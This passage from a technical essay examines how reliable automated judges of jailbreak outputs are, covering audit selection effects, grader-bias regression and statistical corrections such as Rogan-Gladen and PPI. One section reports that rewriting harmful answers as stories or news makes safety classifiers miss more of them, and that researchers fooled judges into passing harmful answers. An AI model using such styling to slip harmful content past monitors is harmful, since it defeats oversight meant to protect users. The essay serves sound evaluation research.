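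The smaller benchmark also omits the 59 requests that were harder for the classifiers, which may include the harms that most need testing. A low success rate on it gives a developer better evidence about the remaining 41 requests but none about the omitted ones. Schwinn and colleagues warn that safety tests may already favour harms that are easy to classify.

### The effect of labeling only flagged answers

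People labeled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. The audit therefore has no information on harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, and it can't measure any judge's overall sensitivity. The selection also made the sample hard to judge, because it removed the plain refusals that any judge would pass and kept the harmless answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. One judge acts as a filter, and a classifier then judges the same answers:

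| Human label and filter's verdict | Classifier flags | Classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, filter flags | 86 | 4 |
| Harmless, filter flags | 75 | 15 |
| Harmful, filter passes | 4 | 6 |
| Harmless, filter passes | 15 | 795 |

The classifier is right on 900 of the 1,000 answers. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, which gives a J of 0.8. But among the 180 answers that the filter flagged, it is right on only 101, or 56%. Its accuracy is lower there because it tends to make the same mistakes as the filter, and the flagged answers contain most of the filter's mistakes, not because it works less well on them.

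The audit's results suggest that something like this happened. HarmBench's classifier was right on only 45% of the Llama model's answers to plain requests, where no attack could have distorted the text. Selection seems to explain that figure better than attack shift does. "Coin flip" therefore describes the classifiers' accuracy on answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, not on everything a model writes.

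Even so, attack success rates are calculated from flagged answers. If nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, success rates that rely on single flags from it could be several times too high. The 22% precision is an average over an uneven mixture of attacks and models, so it is not a sound basis for correcting any particular published result.

### Higher accuracy on ordinary answers

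*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested HarmBench's classifier on 596 answers that HarmBench's creators had collected from many models and attacks. Three people had labeled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The classifier's precision was 0.835 and its sensitivity (which Gao calls recall) was 0.974. Gao also gave three small general-purpose models a short prompt to act as judges.

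The last two columns below follow from Gao's figures. People called 45% of the answers harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Share flagged | Share flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The correction for precision works well for the HarmBench classifier, whose main fault is false alarms. It makes the results worse for the other three judges, because their rates were already too low and the correction can only lower them. As Gao points out, it can't restore harmful answers that a judge missed. A full correction also needs the judge's sensitivity. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have raised the small models' sensitivity considerably.

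The HarmBench classifier's J in Gao's test is about 0.81, compared with −0.10 to 0.16 in the audit results above. Several differences could explain the gap. HarmBench's creators assembled the 596 answers in Gao's test specifically to validate this classifier, so the answers may suit it. Nobody had removed the answers that a different judge passed from that set. The audit also includes small models under heavy attack, whose answers may be stranger than most in Gao's set.

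*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. It compares six judging methods on two sets of answers with human labels. On the first set, 400 answers that included refusals, HarmBench's classifier was right 88.3% of the time. The second set had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with all refusals removed. People had labeled 22% of these as successful jailbreaks, about the same share as in the audit. The best method on this set was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was still right 95.2% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier came third.

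Good judges still do better than guessing when refusals are removed. But removing refusals makes accuracy a poor guide, since a judge that passed all 330 answers would be right on 78% of them. One method with 85.5% accuracy had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. Mu's figures may also overstate how well some methods perform, because the creators of JADES made the first dataset and the creators of another method in the comparison made the second.

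The most favourable assessment comes from Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. They tried 37 general models with five kinds of judge prompt and concluded that judges are a viable alternative to people for "basic quality and security assessments". The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, had an F1 score of 0.96. (The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.)

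The word "basic" matters in that conclusion because only 34 of the 534 items were jailbreak cases, and much of the rest involved tasks such as spotting personal information or comparing two short statements. One person labeled all the items. Biskupski and Kleber also had six of the models review their own verdicts, and nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse. The tools trained specifically for safety, including Llama Guard 3, did worse on average than a small general model, partly because they could not follow new definitions of harm. Some of Llama Guard 3's errors in the audit may likewise come from applying its own list of hazards instead of checking whether the model had done what HarmBench requested.

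The high and low figures are therefore compatible, because a judge can separate refusals and clear failures from obvious harm but still be unable to sort the doubtful answers that another judge has picked out. It is still unknown how much of the audit's result comes from this selection and how much from attacks that distort the text. To find out, someone would have to label a random sample of all the answers from the same attacks, including those that StrongREJECT passed.

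### Harm that a judge misses

False alarms make a model look less safe than it is. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe has more reason to worry about missed harm, which the audit did not measure. Even a moderate rate of missed harm can change a result that depends on a threshold. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models' safeguards against weapons and hacking requests, and calls an attack method "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

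Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator missed a fifth of the successful attacks and raised no false alarms. A method would then need a true success rate of about 94% to be scored at that threshold, so the test would undercount the methods that actually reach it.

The rate at which judges miss harmful answers can change with the style of the answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labeled answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person then labeled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of the labels stayed the same.

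| Safety classifier | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

For HarmBench's classifier, this is an increase from 6 to 18 missed answers out of 50, a large change in a small sample. News style also doubled its missed-harm rate to 24%, while bullet points hardly affected it. A developer could unintentionally improve a model's score by training it to write more like a novelist, without making it any safer. People can also fool judges on purpose. Gao got some judges to pass most or all of the harmful answers tried, and so did Eiras and colleagues.

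Gao recommends that anyone publishing an attack success rate also report the judge's precision and sensitivity on a human-labeled part of the same data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) does much of this. The study removed incoherent answers before judging, checked the judge against human labels in two audits, and corrected its main result for the judge's precision. Correcting for precision was appropriate because the judge had mislabeled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals. The paper also discloses adding one labeling rule after the first audit.

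Measuring sensitivity this way requires people to read answers that the judge passed, which Schwinn and colleagues considered too expensive.

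## Judges compared with experts at the UK AI Security Institute and RAND

Expert labels are expensive, and a simple agreement rate uses little of the information in them. It doesn't show whether a judge is stricter than people or favours some models over others. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method that estimates these biases together with the main result of a test. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

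### A regression that includes the grader

The method is a regression, a formula that predicts a score from several factors and estimates how much each one contributes. A simple version has two factors, the grader and the model that wrote the answer:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person. The model variable is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. β₀ is the average level across graders and models. β₁ is half the difference between the judge and the person, and β₂ is half the difference between the two models.

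φ is a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. Graders have to give whole numbers, for example from 1 to 10, so the regression also estimates the cutpoints (c) that divide the continuous scale into scores. The chance of a score of j or lower is:

P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c_j − φ))

As φ rises, low scores become less likely. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, since moving from 6 to 7 may take much more improvement than moving from 9 to 10.

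In one of the paper's examples, a researcher has to choose between two models. Both models answer the same 50 questions, and the researcher and a judge each grade all 100 answers. The regression gives a negative β₁ and a positive β₂, so the judge is stricter than the researcher and model A is better than model B. The 95% credible interval for each difference (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and assumptions) excludes zero. The researcher can therefore choose model A even though the judge is biased.

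The text gives only the direction of these effects, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose β₀ is 1.0, β₁ is −0.5, β₂ is 0.4 and the cutpoint between 6 and 7 is 1.3. When a person grades model A, φ is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, and the chance of a score of 7 or more is 65%. The same calculation gives the other three figures:

| Chance of a score of 7 or more | Person grades | Judge grades |
|---|---|---|
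| Model A | 65% | 40% |
| Model B | 45% | 23% |

Both graders scored model A higher than model B. But if the judge had graded only model A and the person only model B, model B would have looked better, by 45% to 40%. The regression can separate the difference between graders from the difference between models because both graders scored both models.

This version assumes that the judge is equally strict with both models. Dubois and colleagues add terms to relax such assumptions. A term for each pairing of grader and model can reveal a judge that favours models from its own developer. A term for each question separates hard questions from strict graders. To study the effect of length when graders pick the better of two answers, they add the difference in length, multiplied by a separate coefficient for each grader. A positive coefficient could mean only that longer answers are better, so it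 is more useful to compare the judge's coefficient with the human's.

The regression can also show why graders disagree. In another example, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa, was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores, alpha rose substantially. Most of the disagreement came from a constant difference in strictness between graders, which is easier to correct than random error.

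The paper uses only simulated data, so it demonstrates the method without measuring any real judge. The regression also can't show whether the judge or the person is right when they differ. *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's short summary of the method, says researchers still need to check a judge on the specific task.

### RAND's test of judges against expert grades

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, has tested real judges in this way. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with expert graders on four tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which received the experts' rubric in a single prompt. The error is the average distance between a grader's score and the expert score, as a percentage of the scale.

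| Task | Expert grades | GPT-4.1's error | Non-experts' error | Weaker automatic grader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Two or three experienced graders per essay | 13.4% | 15.9% | 28.6% |
| 48 answers to specialised biology questions | Three biologists per answer | 12.0% | 18.7% | not tested |
| 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online | One biologist per attempt | 3.8% | not tested | 12.9% |
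| 596 HarmBench answers | Three people per answer | 9.8% | not tested | 34.6% |

On the DNA task, an error of 3.8% is about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. The simple prompt's error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the weaker automatic graders on the DNA and HarmBench tasks.

Dev and colleagues also tried four more elaborate methods, such as having a language model refine the rubric or split it into smaller criteria. These rarely helped, and some made the judges much worse. On HarmBench, the refined rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 43.6%. Like Zhang's rewording experiment, this shows that a developer has to validate the exact prompt it will use.

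The non-experts were three administrative assistants, who graded essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory biology, who graded the biology answers. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Dev and colleagues call this comparison a small, preliminary pilot.

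The difference in cost was much clearer. A non-expert took about five hours to grade 47 essays and cost $300. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for $0.19. At a crowdsourcing website's rates, a person would still have cost about $80.

These figures leave out the expert grades needed for the comparison. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to use fewer of them. Several other models score every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and sends experts the subset where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. On average, this needed about a third fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy. It works less well if the judge's disagreements with people and with the other models fall on different items.

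### The case for using judges

The RAND results are fairly strong evidence for using judges. The realistic alternatives to a judge are graders who are cheaper than experts, or a small sample of expert labels. GPT-4.1 did at least as well as RAND's non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost, and much stronger models than GPT-4.1 are now available.

Labeling more answers also reduces sampling error. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and an expert labels 100 random answers perfectly. The standard error of the expert's estimate is about 2.2 percentage points. For a judge that labels 10,000 answers, it is about 0.2 points. Even if the judge's estimate is one point too high, it will more often than not be closer to the truth than the expert's. Statistical methods that combine both sets of labels can give better estimates than either set alone.

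Judges are also fairly consistent with themselves. In *BenGER*, a German-law benchmark discussed below, repeated scores from the same judge had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points out of 100. The highest and lowest scores from three human reviewers were 23.9 points apart on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 14. Different people will vary more than one judge scoring repeatedly, but a developer who hires several graders has to deal with that variation.

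The average error doesn't distinguish small mistakes from large ones, or missed harm from false alarms, and both differences matter for safety. On HarmBench's scale from 0 to 3, an error of 10% could mean that the judge is one point off on 30% of answers or three points off on 10%.

### A test of whether a judge can replace a reviewer

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge could replace one human reviewer, using 45 written solutions to German legal cases. People wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI models of their choice, and AI models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution out of 100 without knowing who had written it. The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model.

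On the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average. Its mean score was almost identical to theirs. To decide whether this was good enough, Nagl and colleagues used the "alt-test", which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one reviewer, and take all the solutions which that person graded.
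2. For each solution, check whether the judge's score or this reviewer's score is closer to the scores of the remaining reviewers. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate how often each of them was at least as close as the other. The judge wins if a statistical test rules out that the reviewer's share is higher by 15 percentage points or more. The judge gets this allowance because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

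With five reviewers, the judge needed three wins. It got exactly three on the human-written solutions and none on the model-written ones.

The judge failed partly because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 model-written solutions. Against one reviewer, the judge was closer on six of nine solutions, which still didn't count as a win. Against another, it was closer on only one of 11. The test therefore didn't establish that the judge is an adequate replacement on model-written answers, but it didn't establish that the judge is a bad one either. The pass is uncertain too. The judge beat 60% of the reviewers, but the 95% interval runs from 15% to 95%.

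The size of the errors is better evidence of a problem. On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers fell to 0.64, and its average error rose from 10.8 to 13.1 points. Two of the five other judges scored model-written solutions much too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 6.8 points above the reviewers' average and model-written ones 18.2 points above it. For a large Qwen model, the differences were 8.7 and 16.7 points. The reviewers agreed with each other about as well on model-written solutions as on the rest, so greater human disagreement doesn't seem to explain the larger errors.

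A developer who measured Gemini's leniency on human-written solutions and subtracted 6.8 points would still overrate the models by about 11 points. The extra terms in Dubois and colleagues' regression can detect this kind of interaction, but only if people have also graded model-written answers. In most safety tests, models write all the answers, so a judge that has passed a check on human-written answers still needs to be checked on model-written answers.

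### Judges and newer models

Even a check on model-written answers may go out of date as models improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges they trained for the task. The judge saw two answers from the same model to a difficult maths problem, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one.

They divided the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained each of three judge models with three methods, which gave nine combinations.

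| Comparison | Change in accuracy over the nine combinations (points) |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models' answers: newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judge retrained on newer models instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judge retrained on newer models instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |

All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers. The mismatch between training and use seems to matter more than any added difficulty in spotting stronger models' mistakes, since in eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on the newer answers did better on those than on the older ones.

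Retraining recovered much of the loss and usually reduced accuracy on older answers only slightly. Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers, which requires less computation, also helped. Singh and colleagues tried this with only one training method, and it reduced the drop for all three judge models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, by 2.1 to 10.2 points.

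The experiment covers small judges and problems with definite answers, so it may not apply to a leading general model that follows a written rubric. It is more relevant to safety classifiers such as HarmBench's, which learned from the answers of models that are now several years old. A developer who uses one should check it again when the subject model changes, much as engineers requalify a software tool after an update.

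### Errors and disagreement in the human labels

Experts often disagree about the grades that these checks rely on. Nagl and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, so the choice of grader could decide whether a student passed.

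Averaging several reviewers helps. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between solutions. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *BenGER*, one reviewer had a reliability of 0.63, so the average of three had 0.84. Reaching 0.95 would take about 11 reviewers. Unreliable labels also limit how well a judge can appear to perform. Even a perfect judge would be expected to have a correlation of at most about 0.92 (the square root of 0.84) with the three-reviewer average. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation of 0.76 on human-written solutions is well below this, so human disagreement accounts for only part of its apparent error.

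Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the experts make, and it can't help when only one expert has supplied the answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems with solutions from specialists. They graded by comparing numerical answers with the specialists' results, because a language model used as judge could introduce its own errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the model's answers to those problems were right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

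As subject models and judges become more capable, a disagreement with an expert is weaker evidence that the model is wrong. A developer can ask experts to re-examine these disagreements, but this misses cases where the expert and the model make the same mistake. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Experts should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where they and the model agree.

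The physicists could settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. Experts judging harmful answers often can't settle theirs by checking the facts, because they may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the answer gives an attacker too much help.

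## Correcting a judge's score with human labels

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct the judge's total without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The correction requires a calibration set with human labels, and any mistakes in those labels carry over into the corrected total.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The answers that a judge flags include harmful ones that it catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

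flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator is Youden's J, which is zero for a judge that performs at chance, so the formula is undefined for such a judge.

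Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of 10,000 answers as harmful. The true rate is then 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%, which is about 260 harmful answers. The judge's 500 flags include 208 of these and 292 harmless answers.

If the specificity is 0.96, the same 5% gives 0.01 / 0.76, or 1.3%, so a one-point drop in specificity halves the estimate. At 0.95 the estimate is zero, and below that it is negative. People would have to label about 1,100 harmless answers to estimate the specificity to within one point either way. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.0%.

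Researchers often have far fewer labels than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that labels pairs of peer-review comments as similar or not. The model was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. Wherever the flagged rate was below 3.2%, the corrected estimate would have been negative, so the study had to set it to zero. Two more mistakes on those 94 pairs would have raised this threshold to 5.3%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

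### When the judge flags nothing

If a judge flags none of 1,000 answers, the correction doesn't help, because it gives zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity is. A developer can still work out an upper limit.

If the judge flags a share p of all answers in the long run, the chance of no flags in 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the flagged rate is below 0.3%. The flagged rate is at least the true rate times the sensitivity, since false alarms can only add to it. Therefore:

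true rate ≤ 0.3% / sensitivity

The limit is about 0.4% if the sensitivity is 0.8, and 1% if it is 0.3. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, there is no limit, because a judge that never flags anything would also produce the result "no harmful answers in 1,000".

The sensitivity is also an estimate. If the judge caught eight of ten harmful answers, the estimate is 0.8, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 0.44. Allowing for both uncertainties at 95% confidence overall raises the limit from 0.4% to about 0.8%. If the judge had caught 80 of 100, the limit would be about 0.5%.

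*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automatic check on the conversations of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Its measured sensitivity was therefore zero, so a correction that divides by sensitivity gives no limit.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But the company had based the pass-or-fail check only on crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of those notes could cause a conversation to fail. Measuring only how well the judge reads a transcript would have missed this fault, so a developer has to measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure that produces the reported number.

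### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. They count a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity corresponds to specificity here, and the reverse. In terms of harm, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

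Here θ is the corrected rate, p is the flagged rate, n is the number of answers the judge labeled, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of answers that people labeled harmless and harmful. The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues add slight adjustments for small samples.

The first term of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of test answers, and running the judge on more answers shrinks it at little cost. The other two terms come from the calibration set, and only more human labels shrink them. All three terms are divided by J², so they are larger when the judge is weak.

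In Lee and colleagues' example, the judge catches 70% of the wrong answers and passes 90% of the right ones, so J is 0.6. The judge flags 70% of a practically unlimited number of answers, so only the calibration terms contribute to the uncertainty. They state that an interval narrower than 0.1 needs about 200 human labels. It needs this many because the judge misses 30% of wrong answers, and dividing by a J of 0.6 increases the resulting uncertainty by two thirds.

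The 200 seems to mean 200 labels of each kind, right and wrong, because their formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 100 of each and just under 0.1 with 200 of each. The example is also unusually favourable. The corrected failure rate is exactly 100%, so they cut off the upper half of the interval, which lies above 100%. If the judge had flagged half of the answers, 100 labels of each kind would have given a width of about 0.21.

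Estimating a low rate of harm takes more labels. In the earlier example, where the judge flags 5% of 10,000 answers, 100 harmful and 100 harmless labels give an interval from 0% to about 7%. Another 900 harmless labels narrow it to between 1.1% and 4.1%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels would assign about seven harmless answers for every harmful one here. When the judge flags nothing, the developer should label harmful answers instead, because the upper limit on the rate of harm then depends on the sensitivity.

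If people are going to label hundreds of answers anyway, they could label a random sample and estimate the rate directly from it. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than this direct one. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. If both are 0.95, the range is 6% to 94%, and at a true rate of 1% both must be about 0.99. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

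### Testing a claim against a limit

A safety claim usually requires a rate to be below some limit, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapted the correction for this purpose. They convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate:

limit on flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × limit on true rate

They then lower the converted limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so that an unsafe model passes at most 5% of the time.

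For the judge in the earlier example, a harm rate below 1% corresponds to a flagged rate below 3.77%. With 10,000 judged answers and calibration labels for 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers, allowing for uncertainty lowers the limit to about 2.8%. The judge flags 3% of harmless answers, so even a model that never gave a harmful answer would usually fail. With labels for 5,000 harmless answers, the limit would be about 3.3%, and that model would usually pass.

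People could establish the same claim for a perfectly safe model by reading 299 random answers and finding none harmful. Feng and colleagues' main simulation tested a limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less. Even at that limit, every practical method did clearly worse than an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates.

If people read every answer that the judge flags, they remove the false alarms, and the estimate no longer depends on the judge's specificity. In the example, they would read 500 answers and confirm about 208 as harmful, or 2.1% of all answers. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives 2.6% again. Labelling another 100 harmful answers to estimate the sensitivity would give an interval of about 2.2% to 3.0%, which is much narrower than before and takes 600 labels instead of 1,100. The interval is valid only if those 100 answers resemble the harmful ones that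 the judge missed in the test.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the total without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer measures how far the judge's rate differs from theirs on that sample:

PPI estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

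Suppose the judge flags 5.0% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 500 similar answers, people call 15 harmful (3.0%) and the judge flags 28 (5.6%). The PPI estimate is 5.0 + 3.0 − 5.6 = 2.4%.

A refined version called PPI++ starts from people's rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

PPI++ estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

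The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow people's. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If the judge caught 12 of the 15 harmful answers in the sample, the best λ is about 0.4. The table compares the methods on these invented figures:

| Method | Estimated harmful rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flagged rate, uncorrected | 5.0% | 0.2 |
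| People's labels only | 3.0% | 0.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| PPI | 2.4% | 0.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.8% | 0.6 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest standard error, but it would stay near 5% however many answers the judge labeled. Rogan-Gladen and PPI are less precise than the human labels alone because this judge's errors are harder to estimate than the rate of harmful answers. It makes 19 mistakes on a sample with only 15 harmful answers. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight.

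Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the ordering of the three corrections holds generally. In large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any judge that is better than chance but not perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as any regular method.

They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using two judges whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. The win rate must be between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide barely narrows it down.

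### Reusing a calibration set

PPI's advantage depends on a random sample. A developer who needs more harmful examples may build a calibration set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. The judge in the first example would flag 80 of the harmful answers and 3 of the harmless ones, or 41.5% of the set, while people flag 50%. PPI would then add the 8.5-point difference to the judge's 5% and report 13.5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 2.6%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportion of harmful answers.

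Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. They showed in theory and by simulation that it still works under this kind of distribution shift, while PPI and two other methods become biased. The proof assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label, so a harmful answer must be as likely to be caught in the calibration set as in the test. They consider this assumption plausible if the judge and its prompt stay the same.

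If a judge's error rates stay the same across models, a developer can measure them once and reuse them for every new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they differ. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large judging whether their answers were correct. J is the same whichever label counts as positive.

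On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
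| PPI++, one set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction made the error worse and still gave an interval that was far from zero. The algebra explains why. If both models share the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves:

corrected difference = uncorrected difference / J

A shared correction can therefore never reverse the judge's ranking of two models. It only enlarges the gap by dividing it by the judge's J, so with Qwen's J of 0.38, a gap of −12.7 becomes about −33. With a separate calibration set for each model, Rogan-Gladen no longer gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction, but its interval was too wide to use. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the difference. The pattern was the same with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

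Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share a calibration set, but sharing one can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for their difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

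Lee and colleagues' proof and Fiedler's result are consistent, because Fiedler tested a case where the proof's assumption fails. His example is severe, since a J of 0.09 is close to guessing and many judges are much better. But the assumption looks doubtful for safety judges too, because their accuracy in the human audit of jailbreak tests varied with the subject model and the attack. A developer who wants to show that a new model is safer than the last one should label some of the new model's answers before reusing old error rates.

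### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the subject model, no method of removing the judge's bias can save more than half of the human labels. This limit holds even with a good random sample, however many answers the judge labels.

The theorem applies when the labels are yes-or-no, people label a random sample, and the method is unbiased (right on average). "No more accurate" means that the judge's labels match human labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the subject model succeeds. In a safety test, the model succeeds when its answer is safe.

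The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method in this setting can beat PPI with the best λ. The most that it can multiply the value of each human label by is:

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. A search over all the error rates that the condition allows found that ρ² never exceeds 0.5, so the gain never exceeds two.

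As an example of the best case, suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 10 harmless answers. Its labels match the human labels on 99% of answers, and the model is safe on 99%, so the condition holds. For this judge, ρ² is 0.495 and the gain is 1.98. As harm becomes rarer, the gain approaches two. Any other pattern of errors that meets the condition gives a smaller gain.

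In safety tests, even quite good judges are often no more accurate than the model they judge. The model's accuracy here is the share of its answers that are safe, which is also how often a judge that passed every answer would agree with people. If a model is harmful 1% of the time, a judge that is right on 98.9% of answers is therefore still less accurate than the model. In the invented sample of 500, the judge was right 96.2% of the time and the model was safe 97% of the time. With PPI++, the 500 labels gave about the same precision as 720 labels would without the judge.

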